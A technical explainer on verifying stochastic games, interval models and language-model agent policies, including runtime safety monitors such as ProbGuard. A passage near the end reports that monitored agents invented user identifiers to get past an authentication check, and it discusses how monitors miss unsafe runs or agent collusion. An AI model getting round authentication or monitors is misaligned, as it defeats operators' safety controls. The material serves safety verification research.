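In one example, three cars are at an intersection, and car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car gets 5 for going safely and −5 for yielding, but if all three yield, each gets −10. In an accident, the car with right of way gets −100 and the car that should have yielded gets −1,000.

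| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Fairest Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
| Fairest correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fairest correlated equilibrium works like a traffic light that lets cars 1 and 3 go half the time and car 2 go the other half. Without a signal, the fairest equilibrium has car 1 always yield, car 2 yield with probability 0.86 and car 3 yield with probability 0.985, so usually nobody moves. Every car then gets a lower value than even car 2 gets in the first row. The fairness measure doesn't account for how low the values are, so it is worth comparing the values themselves before using a fair solution.

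Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, because finding one with the largest sum in a state takes only a linear program with one variable for each joint action. For four users of the ALOHA protocol, this took 59 seconds, compared with 1,043 seconds for the best Nash equilibrium. The fair version is slower because it needs extra logical constraints. In the ALOHA experiments, a fair signal gave all users the same expected time to send their packet and changed the total by less than 2%. These results apply only if the real system has such a signal and every agent receives it.

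### What an equilibrium rules out

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating as long as the others keep to their strategies and have the goals stated in the formula. (Robust equilibria also allow for errors in the model's probabilities.) But a player can do badly if the others act differently. In the stag hunt, if player 1 joins expecting 6 but the coalition stays at home, player 1 gets 0, when it could have ensured 2. On the radio channel, user 1 waits for user 2 to finish, so if user 2 has broken down and never transmits, user 1 never sends anything.

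The agents may also follow different equilibria. The radio game has a second equilibrium that reverses the roles in the synthesised one, so that user 2 waits for user 1. Both equilibria give each user 0.81. If each user's designer picks the equilibrium in which their own user goes first, both transmit together and succeed with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56. If each picks the one in which their user waits, neither ever transmits. A true equilibrium formula establishes only that at least one suitable equilibrium exists. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention another tool, EVE, that can check whether a property holds in every equilibrium, but only for games without chance.

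A player may have no reason to follow an equilibrium, because deviating may leave its profit unchanged. In a public good game from the paper on several coalitions, three players each have €10 and can invest none, half or all of it. The game multiplies the total invested by a factor *f* and divides the result equally among them. With *f* = 2, each euro invested returns only two-thirds of a euro to the investor, so nobody invests. With *f* = 3, it returns exactly one euro, so a player's profit depends only on what the others invest. Every combination of investments is then an equilibrium, although the paper lists only two. The tool would report the best one, in which everyone invests everything and gains €20, but any one player would gain just as much by investing nothing.

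Players may still gain by deviating from an equilibrium together. In the same paper's three-player prisoner's dilemma, everyone gets 7 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Defecting is always better for the individual, so the only equilibrium has everyone defect. All three would gain by switching to cooperation together, and so would any two, who would get 3 each while the third got 9. To look for such gains, a user can fix the strategies of the players outside a coalition, compute the coalition's best result in the remaining model and compare it with what its members get at the equilibrium.

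A case study by Šimaitis shows why it is worth testing coalitions as well as individuals. It concerns a microgrid where neighbouring households share locally generated electricity. Under an existing protocol, a manager contacts one household at random in each step. If the household has an appliance to run, it starts the appliance immediately when the current cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise only with an agreed probability. Simulations had shown that this reduced peak demand and total cost, provided that every household followed the rule.

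Šimaitis modelled two to seven households over three days of 16 steps each. In each step, a running appliance is worth 1/n to its household, where n is the number of appliances running. When two are running, each is worth 1/2 and the cost is above the limit of 1.5. A household that ignores the limit and starts a third appliance gets 1/3 in that step instead of nothing, and reduces the value of the other two to 1/3 each. Coalition analysis showed that households could gain by breaking the protocol, which simulations where every household followed it could not have revealed. Adding a penalty removed that gain.

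Faulty agents can also change an equilibrium. The paper on several coalitions examines a protocol in which three agents each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to learn it. In each round, every agent privately flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, and is supposed to send its share to the others if it gets heads. The agents then reveal their coins. The game ends if everyone has the secret or somebody has cheated. Otherwise, the agents start again with new shares. An agent gets 1 if all three learn the secret, 2 if it alone does and 0 if nobody does.

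If the other two agents always follow the protocol, a self-interested agent gains from cheating only when α is above 0.5. If one of the other two is faulty and fails with probability 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.4. A designer who chose α = 0.45 assuming the other two agents were reliable would therefore give the self-interested agent a reason to cheat if one of them were faulty.

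## When the transition probabilities are uncertain

In the secret-sharing protocol, the safe range for the coin's bias depended on how often a faulty agent fails. A designer would have to estimate that rate, but the methods so far treat every transition probability as exact. An interval model instead gives each probability a lower and an upper bound, and a guarantee has to hold for every value between them.

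### Chance and ignorance

PRISM's *Autonomous drone*, a tutorial on interval models, combines two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the randomness of the wind, which can disturb a drone's flight over a grid in three ways, each with a probability of about 0.1. The second is that the engineer does not know these probabilities exactly, and knows less about them further to the right. The model therefore allows an error of up to *e* in column 1, 2*e* in column 2 and so on. With *e* = 0.02, each disturbance has a probability between 0.08 and 0.12 in column 1, and between 0.02 and 0.18 in column 4. More measurements would narrow these intervals but would not make the wind less random.

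The size of *e* can change the best route. If *e* is small, the best route is a detour around the obstacles through the right-hand columns. If *e* is large enough, flying straight past the obstacles gives a better guarantee, because the engineer knows more about the wind there.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose a robot tries an action *N* times in the same state and counts how often it reaches a particular next state. The observed fraction estimates the transition probability. To turn it into an interval, *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

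√(ln(2/γ) / 2*N*)

on either side. The interval then misses the true probability with a chance of at most γ.

A guarantee about the whole model requires every interval to contain its true probability. The usual solution, described in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), is to divide the permitted chance of error equally among the unknown probabilities. The two-route robot has one unknown probability for each route, so for 95% confidence overall, each interval may have at most a 0.025 chance of missing the true value. A margin of 0.1 then requires 220 trials of each route. If the short route succeeds in 176 trials and the long route in 110, the intervals are 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.6.

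Dividing the error among more unknown probabilities adds relatively few trials. With a thousand probabilities instead of two, each would need 530 trials. Narrowing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01, however, takes a hundred times as many trials. Methods designed for counts of successes give narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality. For 80 successes in 100 trials, a single 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.94 by Hoeffding and 0.71 to 0.87 by the Clopper–Pearson method. If nobody has tried an action, its interval is 0 to 1.

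Any guarantee computed from the intervals holds with the same 95% confidence. That confidence accounts only for sampling error, not for a difference in conditions, such as running the trials on a dry floor when the robot works on a wet one.

### The two-route robot with intervals

PRISM accepts intervals in place of probabilities, so only two lines of the robot model change:

```
[short] s=0 -> [0.7,0.9] : (s'=1) + [0.1,0.3] : (s'=2);
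[long]  s=0 -> [0.4,0.6] : (s'=1) + [0.4,0.6] : (s'=0);
```

Each query now specifies `min` or `max` twice, first for the strategy and then for the unknown probabilities. With `Pmaxmin=?`, PRISM finds the best strategy in the worst case, and with `Pmaxmax=?`, the best strategy in the best case.

With one step left, the short route guarantees a success probability of at least 0.7, and the long route at least 0.4. With two steps left, the robot should take the long route first and, if that fails, the short one. In the worst case, this succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 under the point estimates.

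| Quantity | Worst case | Point estimates | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability of arriving within one step | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Best probability of arriving within two steps | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Best probability of ever arriving | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fewest expected attempts | 2.5 | 2 | 1.67 |

The best strategy happens to be the same in all three columns. PRISM's manual has an example where it differs. A robot can take a fast route that succeeds with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or a slow route that succeeds with probability 0.8. The slow route maximizes the worst-case probability of success, while the fast route maximizes the best-case probability.

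### Why lower bounds must be above zero

The robot is still certain to arrive eventually, as it would be with any positive lower bound for the long route. But if the lower bound is 0, the long route may never work. The short route then gives the best guarantee, and the worst-case probability of ever arriving drops from 1 to 0.7.

If the long route's probability of success can be arbitrarily small but not 0, the robot's chance of arriving depends on whether that probability can change between attempts. If it is fixed, a robot that keeps trying will arrive with probability 1. But if it can change, it might shrink from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16 and so on, like player 2's chance of throwing in hide-or-run, and the robot would then arrive with probability at most 1/2. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* treats these two interpretations separately. With a positive lower bound, the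 robot arrives with probability 1 under both.

Data alone cannot always provide such a bound. If a robot has tried a route 50 times without success, the interval for its success probability starts at 0. Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods often assume the modeller knows which transitions are possible, and replace a lower bound of 0 with a small positive number. The drone tutorial uses 0.0001. For the two-route robot, that replacement would raise the guarantee from 0.7 back to 1 solely because it assumes the long route can work, and the robot might still need 10,000 attempts on average.

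### Nature as a player

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends interval transition probabilities to games in which players move at the same time. It adds an imaginary player called nature, which picks the transition probabilities from the intervals. When one side wants to maximise a probability or reward and the other to minimise it, nature joins the minimising side.

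This turns the interval game into an ordinary concurrent game:

1. In state *s*, the players choose a joint action *a* as usual.
2. The game moves to a new intermediate state (*s*, *a*), which records their choice.
3. Nature picks a distribution that respects the intervals for *s* and *a*.
4. Chance draws the next state from that distribution.

Nature has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but only the extreme ones matter. For the short route, one extreme gives the robot a 0.7 probability of arriving and 0.3 of breaking, and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. Every other permitted distribution is a mixture of these two, so it cannot be worse for the robot than the worse of them. The new game is therefore finite, and existing methods can solve it.

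In this construction, nature moves after the players. It could instead fix all the probabilities before play and let the players see them. He and Parker prove that this makes no difference to the value:

sup over σ₁ of (inf over σ₂ and *P* of the result) = inf over *P* of (sup over σ₁ of (inf over σ₂ of the result)),

where *P* is nature's choice and σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' strategies. The proof uses the fact that the enlarged game is determined, so the two sides can reveal their strategies in either order. The theorem means that learning the true probabilities would not improve player 1's worst-case guarantee. It could still help in practice, since the true probabilities are probably not the worst possible ones.

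If there is a deadline, nature's worst choice of probabilities can depend on the time left, just as a player's best move can. Adapting in this way may produce a worse outcome for the player than any fixed set of probabilities would, so the computed guarantee still holds but may be too low.

### One update of an interval game

At each step of value iteration, the tool finds nature's choice for every joint action without building the intermediate states. It gives each possible next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the next states with the lowest values, up to their upper bounds. For the short route, the lower bounds are 0.7 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 goes to breaking down. The resulting averages form a matrix, which the tool solves with the same linear program as before.

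Suppose a radio user sends one message on one of two channels while an attacker jams one of them. If the attacker picks the other channel, the message gets through with probability 0.7 to 0.9 on channel 1 and 0.3 to 0.7 on channel 2. Nature picks the lower bounds, which gives this matrix:

| | Attacker jams 1 | Attacker jams 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **User picks 1** | 0 | 0.7 |
| **User picks 2** | 0.3 | 0 |

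The user's best strategy is to pick channel 1 with probability 0.3, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.21. A user who relied on the midpoints, 0.8 and 0.5, would pick channel 1 with probability 0.385 and expect a success probability of at least 0.308, but that strategy guarantees only about 0.185.

### Robust equilibria

Intervals are harder to handle when the players have separate goals. He and Parker define a robust equilibrium as a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals. A game may have no robust equilibrium, even if it has a Nash equilibrium for each individual choice of probabilities.

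The robot with a fast and a slow route shows why, even with no other players. A robot on the slow route would gain by switching if the fast route succeeds with probability 0.9, and a robot on the fast route would gain by switching if that probability is 0.7. Choosing between the routes at random doesn't help, because in either case the robot would gain by always taking the better one. The robot can guarantee a success probability of 0.8, but no strategy is best for every value in the interval.

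This example also contradicts the paper's theorem that robust equilibria and robust optimal strategies are the same when the players' goals are directly opposed. The robot's problem becomes such a game if we add an opponent with no real choices. Taking the slow route is then robustly optimal but is not a robust equilibrium. The method for computing guarantees does not depend on this theorem, because a separate result shows that the enlarged game has the same value.

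To look for robust equilibria, He and Parker let nature minimise the sum of the players' results. This produces candidates, but some of them fail for other probabilities. In their example, two players each choose A or B, and *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.4:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.2, 0.7 | 2*p*, 1 − *p* |

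If both play B, the sum is 1 + *p*, so nature picks *p* = 0.2. The players then get 0.4 and 0.8, and neither gains by switching to A. But if *p* is 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 from B and would get 0.7 by switching to A. Both playing B is therefore not a robust equilibrium, though both playing A is.

A filtering step removes such candidates. For each player, the tool fixes the other player's strategy and computes the most the player could gain by deviating, using the probabilities most favourable to the deviation. It keeps a candidate only if this gain is zero, or at most ε for goals without a deadline. If no candidates remain in some state, the algorithm stops without an answer. This happened in the tests when two robots each had to minimise their expected time to cross a grid, even though the intervals allowed an error of only 0.01.

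### Benchmarks

He and Parker built their method into PRISM-games and tested it on the case studies from 2020. They replaced every probability other than 0 and 1 with an interval, usually 0.01 either side of the original value. The tests ran on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. The times below are for the numerical part of the computation.

| Model | Type of result | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
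|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, 36 months | guarantee | 1,398,441 | 722 s | 831 s |
| User and service providers | guarantee | 104,897 | 3,522 s | 3,725 s |
| ALOHA, expected time | guarantee | 2,237,981 | 4,667 s | 4,257 s |
| Two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | equilibrium | 20,450 | 5 s | 2,882 s |
| Three users sharing a channel | equilibrium | 33,886 | 1,148 s | 6,109 s |

Intervals add little time to the larger guarantee computations. The ALOHA model was even faster with intervals, because its values converged in fewer iterations. Equilibria can take hundreds of times longer, because the tool has to filter candidates in every state at every step. The paper reports that the largest equilibrium model solved within two hours had about 0.4 million states, but its appendix lists 72,566 states for the same ALOHA settings.

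Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over many steps, a problem that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes for models learned from data. In He and Parker's example, two robots must each cross a grid before a deadline. Intervals of ±0.01 on the transition probabilities reduce the sum of the robots' success probabilities from 1.55 to 1.50 on a 4 × 4 grid, and by nearly a fifth, from 0.49 to 0.40, on a 12 × 12 grid.

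Some of the reported values are not worst cases for the player named in the query. Robot 1's minimum expected time to cross the 12 × 12 grid is 13.15 steps with exact probabilities and 12.84 with intervals. If nature were maximising the time, it could choose the original probabilities, so the time could not fall below 13.15. Nature apparently minimised the time too, which helps the robot. The expected-time results for ALOHA show the same pattern. A user who needs a worst-case time or cost should therefore check whether nature minimises or maximises it.

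### Probabilities with a common cause

The method of He and Parker assumes that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and joint action. This keeps each update simple, but it can be too cautious when several probabilities depend on the same unknown quantity. For example, a robot may have the same worn wheel in every corridor, but the method lets nature choose a different amount of wear in each one.

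Schnitzer and colleagues use such connections to learn more from the same data. In their example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable channels. The chance of successful communication at each position is a known combination of the channels' unknown reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose measurements put θ₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 and θ₂ between 0.6 and 0.8. At a position where the chance is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, it then lies between 0.65 and 0.85, even if the rover has never been there. If that position were treated separately, its interval would be 0 to 1.

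If two transitions have exactly the same formula, the modeller can also pool their counts. But linking probabilities makes finding the best strategy NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore solve simpler models that include all the linked possibilities and some impossible ones. The resulting guarantees are still valid, and in their experiments the uncertainty was substantially smaller than with separate intervals.

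Intervals also cannot represent a transition that the modeller left out, such as a breakdown on the long route. Even with no breakdowns in 220 trials, the breakdown rate could be as high as about 1.4% at 95% confidence. Adding a breakdown transition with that upper bound would reduce the guaranteed probability of ever arriving from 1 to about 0.97.

### Inferring the parameters of a world model

Larger systems may need several models whose parameters depend on each other. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework for verifying such sets of models. Its world models are sets of Markov chains, MDPs, games and similar models that engineers write by hand, with some parameters inferred from data.

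One example uses four models for a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. The first covers picking up the coat, the second covers the image classifiers that judge whether the person is all right, and the third covers the choice of classifier. The fourth, which covers the dressing itself, is a POMDP because the robot cannot observe the person's true state. The robot chooses between dressing the person quickly and dressing them slowly, which is more likely to succeed if something is wrong.

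ULTIMATE uses two kinds of parameter. External parameters, such as the chance that the arm grasps the coat, come from experiments, logs or expert knowledge. Dependency parameters come from checking another model. For example, the tool computes the probability of picking up the coat within 90 seconds and passes it to the dressing model. ULTIMATE works out which models depend on which, then runs the necessary checks in order. When dependencies are circular, it has to solve the models together. For example, the choice of classifier depends on how accurate the monitoring is, which in turn depends on the classifier in use.

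Engineers can estimate the external parameters from the data alone or use Bayesian inference to combine the data with prior knowledge. Suppose an engineer expects the arm to succeed 80% of the time and gives this estimate the weight of ten attempts. If the arm then succeeds in 14 of 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is (8 + 14)/(10 + 20), or about 0.73. With little data, the result depends heavily on the weight the engineer gave the first guess.

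An error in one estimate also affects the models that depend on that estimate. If the arm makes an attempt every 30 seconds on average and retries after half of its failures, a success rate of 0.8 per attempt gives it a 0.83 chance of having the coat within 90 seconds. A success rate of 0.7 reduces this to 0.76, and the dressing model starts from 0.76 instead of 0.83.

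## Verifying trained policies and language-model agents

PRISM-games derives each strategy from a model, so the strategy is correct for that model by construction, apart from numerical error. A trained neural network or language model can also provide an action in any state, but those actions are not derived from the PRISM-games model and have to be checked afterwards. The check can be exact if the environment is a known MDP and the policy depends only on the current state. Language-model agents rarely meet the second condition, so researchers have restricted the agent, checked only its most likely outputs, or learned an approximate model from recorded runs.

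### Building the chain that a policy induces

Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, just as fixing a computed strategy does. A computed strategy comes as a table of actions, whereas a network has to be queried one state at a time:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Ask the policy for its action there.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to.
4. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.

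Suppose the two-route robot has a battery that starts at 10 and loses one unit per attempt, which gives 33 combinations of position and charge. A policy that takes the short route needs only one query, because the first attempt ends either at the goal or in a breakdown. A policy that always takes the long route needs ten queries, and its chain has 21 states. This policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. Neither result depends on what the policy would do in the remaining states, because the robot never reaches them. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and design don't matter.

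The result applies only to the trained policy. A model checker can also compute the best probability any policy could achieve in the same MDP, which shows how far the trained policy is from optimal.

### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied this method to five small open-weight models. In their policy, a template writes the current state into a prompt, the language model replies, and a parser turns the reply into an action. The result applies to all three parts together, so rewording the prompt could change it. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, then passed the finished chain to Storm.

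In the first task, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. A move goes in the intended direction one time in three and otherwise slips sideways. In the second, a taxi must reach a filling station before its fuel runs out. In the third, a trader buys and sells shares and must avoid bankruptcy. The table gives the probability of failure, with a network trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

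| Policy | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The best possible chance of crossing the lake is 14/17, or about 0.82, so the trained network's 0.18 chance of falling in is about as low as a policy that tries to cross can get. Mistral's policy has no chance of falling in, but it never reaches the goal either. Its chain has only four reachable cells and ten transitions, and the only policy that fits those numbers and never falls in is to go up from every cell in the top row. The agent pushes against the edge of the grid and slides back and forth forever. The query covered only falling in, and a second query about reaching the goal would have returned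 0.

The same caution applies to the zeros for bankruptcy, because a trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt. In the taxi task, four of the five language-model chains have 11 states and 11 transitions, and the fifth has six of each. Every state therefore has a single successor, and one simulated run would have given the same answer. The comparison with the trained network is also uneven in this task, because the language models were given only their position and fuel, while the network was trained to carry passengers too.

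Running the language models took almost all the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours to produce a 17-state chain for Frozen Lake, compared with 13 seconds for Llama. These models are very weak by current standards, and Gross and colleagues aimed to show that the method works, not to find good prompts. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

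### What decisions without memory leave out

Each query in that study was a fresh prompt containing only the current state. Most language-model agents instead work from a growing transcript of their earlier actions, tool results and messages. The whole transcript can in principle serve as the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the transcript's length. A move on the frozen lake has up to three outcomes, so there are up to 59,049 transcripts after ten moves and about 3.5 billion after twenty. At one query per second, querying the model on every twenty-move transcript would take more than a century.

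Fixing the seed is a further restriction. Suppose a language model controls the original two-route robot and answers "long" with probability 0.9 and "short" with probability 0.1. With a fixed seed it may answer "long" every time, and the check then reports that the robot reaches the goal with probability 1. If it draws a fresh answer for each attempt, the probability *x* satisfies

*x* = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*x*),

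which gives about 0.964. An exact check of the second agent needs the probability of each answer, and Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide it. Repeated queries could estimate those probabilities, and the modeller could then use intervals.

### Checking the text a model may produce

Where the token probabilities are available, the generated text can itself be the Markov chain. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat each piece of text as a state. (PCTL is the logic of the P operator.) A transition adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, with the probability that the language model gives it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to continue a text by five tokens, so their tool, LLMChecker, cuts down the tree:

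- At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α.
- It never keeps more than *k* tokens.
- It merges all the others into one dead-end state.
- It stops after *L* tokens.

For example, if the candidates for the next token have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, then α = 0.8 keeps the first two and assigns the remaining probability of 0.2 to the dead end. A scoring function labels each text, for instance by counting male and female terms. Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given label.

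One test began with "The player won because" and used α = 0.8, *k* = 15 and *L* = 5. Mistral-7B's tree had about 255,000 states. Male terms predominated at some point with probability 0.0365, and female terms with probability 0.0030. For Llama-2-7B, the probabilities were 0.0003 and less than 0.0001.

These figures count only the branches that survived the cut. Each step can drop up to 0.2 of the remaining probability, so five steps can drop up to

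1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

and more if the limit of 15 tokens takes effect first. The figure of 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound, and the true probability could be far higher. The results do not even prove that male terms are more likely than female ones in the full model. A query for the probability of reaching the dead end would show how much each tree had lost.

In a smaller test on Gemma-2B, over two tokens with α = 0.9, the probability of male terms was 0.005 with no practical limit on the number of tokens and 0.004 with a limit of nine. The limit reduced the tree from 9,637 states to 499.

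The cut is most damaging for rare failures. If a model produces a forbidden word with probability 0.001 at every step, the word appears within five tokens in about one in 200 texts. But such an unlikely token will usually be dropped, and the computed probability may then be 0. Lower bounds are more useful for showing that something does happen. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B continued with a near copy of the original with probability at least 0.33, compared with 0.06 for Gemma-2B. Including the dropped branches could not lower these figures.

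### Learning a chain from recorded runs

An agent that works in a kitchen or on a website usually has no ready-made MDP. One can instead build a Markov chain by recording many runs, describing each moment with a few yes-or-no facts, and counting how often one combination of facts follows another. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a chain to predict whether an agent is likely to reach an unsafe state.

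In the main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The designer chooses three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each combination of answers becomes an abstract state. In the recorded runs, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of about 0.17.

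Some possible transitions may not occur in the recorded runs, so ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition the designer considers possible. If an abstract state has three possible successors and the runs visited it five times without going to the unsafe one, the unsafe transition gets probability 1/8 instead of 0. With so few visits, the added counts affect the estimate almost as much as the data.

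PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each abstract state. When this falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested it on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
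| Stop if safety is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if safety is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the stricter threshold prevents most unsafe runs largely by preventing most runs from finishing. Warnings preserve much more of the agent's usefulness.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned before every violation, but the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but every safe scenario then triggered a false alarm.

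The paper's error bounds require between 185 and 1,016 runs for each driving model to estimate probabilities within 0.1 of their true values with 95% confidence, and between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household model under a stronger guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lowest figure, 185, for a single probability. The experiments used 30 runs per model, for which the same inequality gives a margin of about 0.25. The results are evidence that the interventions reduced unsafe behaviour in these tests, but the individual probability estimates could be far from the true values.

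A warning also changes the agent's behaviour, whereas the chain is based on recordings of an agent that received no warnings. *TOWARD SAFE LLM AGENTS*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports an extreme case among agents that carry out customer transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

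Two related systems differ in how they build the model. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentGuard learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks it repeatedly. Unlike a Markov chain, an MDP also allows best-case and worst-case queries. TriCEGAR (Koohestani and colleagues, 2026) derives its abstraction from recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language-model agents, groups TriCEGAR with ProbGuard and notes that TriCEGAR provides diagnostics for refining the abstraction.

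### When one abstract state hides two situations

More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot correct a poor choice of predicates. Suppose the household agent is cooking and sometimes has to leave the kitchen. In half its runs, the instruction about the stove is still in its prompt, and the agent returns from each of three trips and then turns off the stove. In the other half, newer text has pushed the instruction out of the prompt, and the agent stays away too long on its first trip. The three predicates do not distinguish these runs until the agent has already been away too long.

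Take one run of each kind. Between them, the agent is in the kitchen with the stove on five times. It leaves four times and turns off the stove once. It is away four times, of which it returns three times and stays away too long once. With unlimited data, the learned chain therefore has these probabilities:

- From the kitchen, the agent leaves with probability 0.8 and turns off the stove with probability 0.2.
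- From outside, it returns with probability 0.75 and stays away too long with probability 0.25.

Let *u* be the probability of an unsafe outcome from the kitchen and *v* the probability from outside. Then *u* = 0.8*v* and *v* = 0.25 + 0.75*u*, which gives *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.625.

| Question | Learned chain | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Will the run ever become unsafe? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Will it become unsafe within two steps? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
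| Will it become unsafe once the agent has returned from a trip? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Will it become unsafe if the agent is on its second trip? | 0.625 | 0 |

The first answer is right because any chain learned from unlimited complete runs, with no added counts, reproduces the average number of visits to each abstract state, and therefore the overall probability of each final outcome. Comparing the chain with the agent's overall failure rate would therefore reveal no error, even though the other three answers are far off. A monitor relies on answers like the last two.

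In this example, the computed probability of staying safe is 0.5 in the kitchen and 0.375 outside. No threshold separates the runs that are certain to go wrong from those in which the agent would return. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor never intervenes, and with a threshold of 0.4, it intervenes on every trip.

A fourth predicate, recording whether the instruction is still in the prompt, would fully correct the chain. But the designer would have to know that this fact matters, and almost anything in a language model's prompt can affect its next action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds do not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction.

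### Testing whether a learned chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests that a chain must pass before anyone relies on it. The first checks whether the previous state helps predict the next state once the current state is known. The second compares the number of steps successful runs take with the number the chain predicts.

The first test would miss the problem, because the household agent has always just come from the kitchen, so looking one step further back doesn't help predict whether it returns. The second test would catch it, because every successful run takes exactly seven steps, while the chain predicts that 40% of successes take only one. In the paper's experiments, on 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two, the first test rejected the chain every time and the second never did. Both tests are therefore needed, but passing them doesn't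 rule out a hidden fact that affects neither.

The tool in that paper, TraceToChain, groups the steps of a run automatically instead of using hand-chosen predicates. For each of seven sets of 400 runs, it fitted a Markov chain to half the runs and used the chain to predict the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. However, the runs were synthetic, generated by a Markov chain with some noise, so the experiment shows that the tool can recover a chain when one underlies the data. The paper leaves real benchmark runs to future work, and it is unknown how often they would pass.

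Hidden differences also affect predictions about repeated attempts. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. A chain fitted to all the runs gives a success probability of 0.5. Treating three attempts at the same task as independent then gives a 0.125 chance that all succeed and a 0.875 chance that at least one does. Both chances are actually 0.5, because the attempts either all succeed or all fail. The paper proves that when attempts share hidden conditions, assuming independence always underestimates the first chance and overestimates the second. It suggests using the gap between the predicted and actual figures as a warning sign.

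### Games between learned agents

In a game, one can query a single agent's policy and compute its worst case against an opponent, as for a synthesised strategy. Fixing the seed would be a serious mistake here, because a language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt plays rock-paper-scissors predictably, and an opponent who knows its policy wins the first round. The model's guaranteed probability of winning a round before its opponent does is 0, compared with 1/2 for a player who chooses each move with equal probability.

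Few studies have examined such games. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, verifying or enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. They classified only ProbGuard as probabilistic. One other study used temporal logic to check a language model's division of tasks among several robots for collisions and steps in the wrong order. The survey lists multi-agent verification as an open problem, because checking agents one at a time can miss collusion and failures that spread from one agent to another. When the team repeated the search in September, they found ten earlier studies, including AgentGuard, that met the criteria but were missing from the first set.

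In the games that Kwiatkowska and colleagues described in 2022, the agents use neural networks only for perception, and the solution method computes their strategies. A language-model agent, however, uses its neural network to make decisions.

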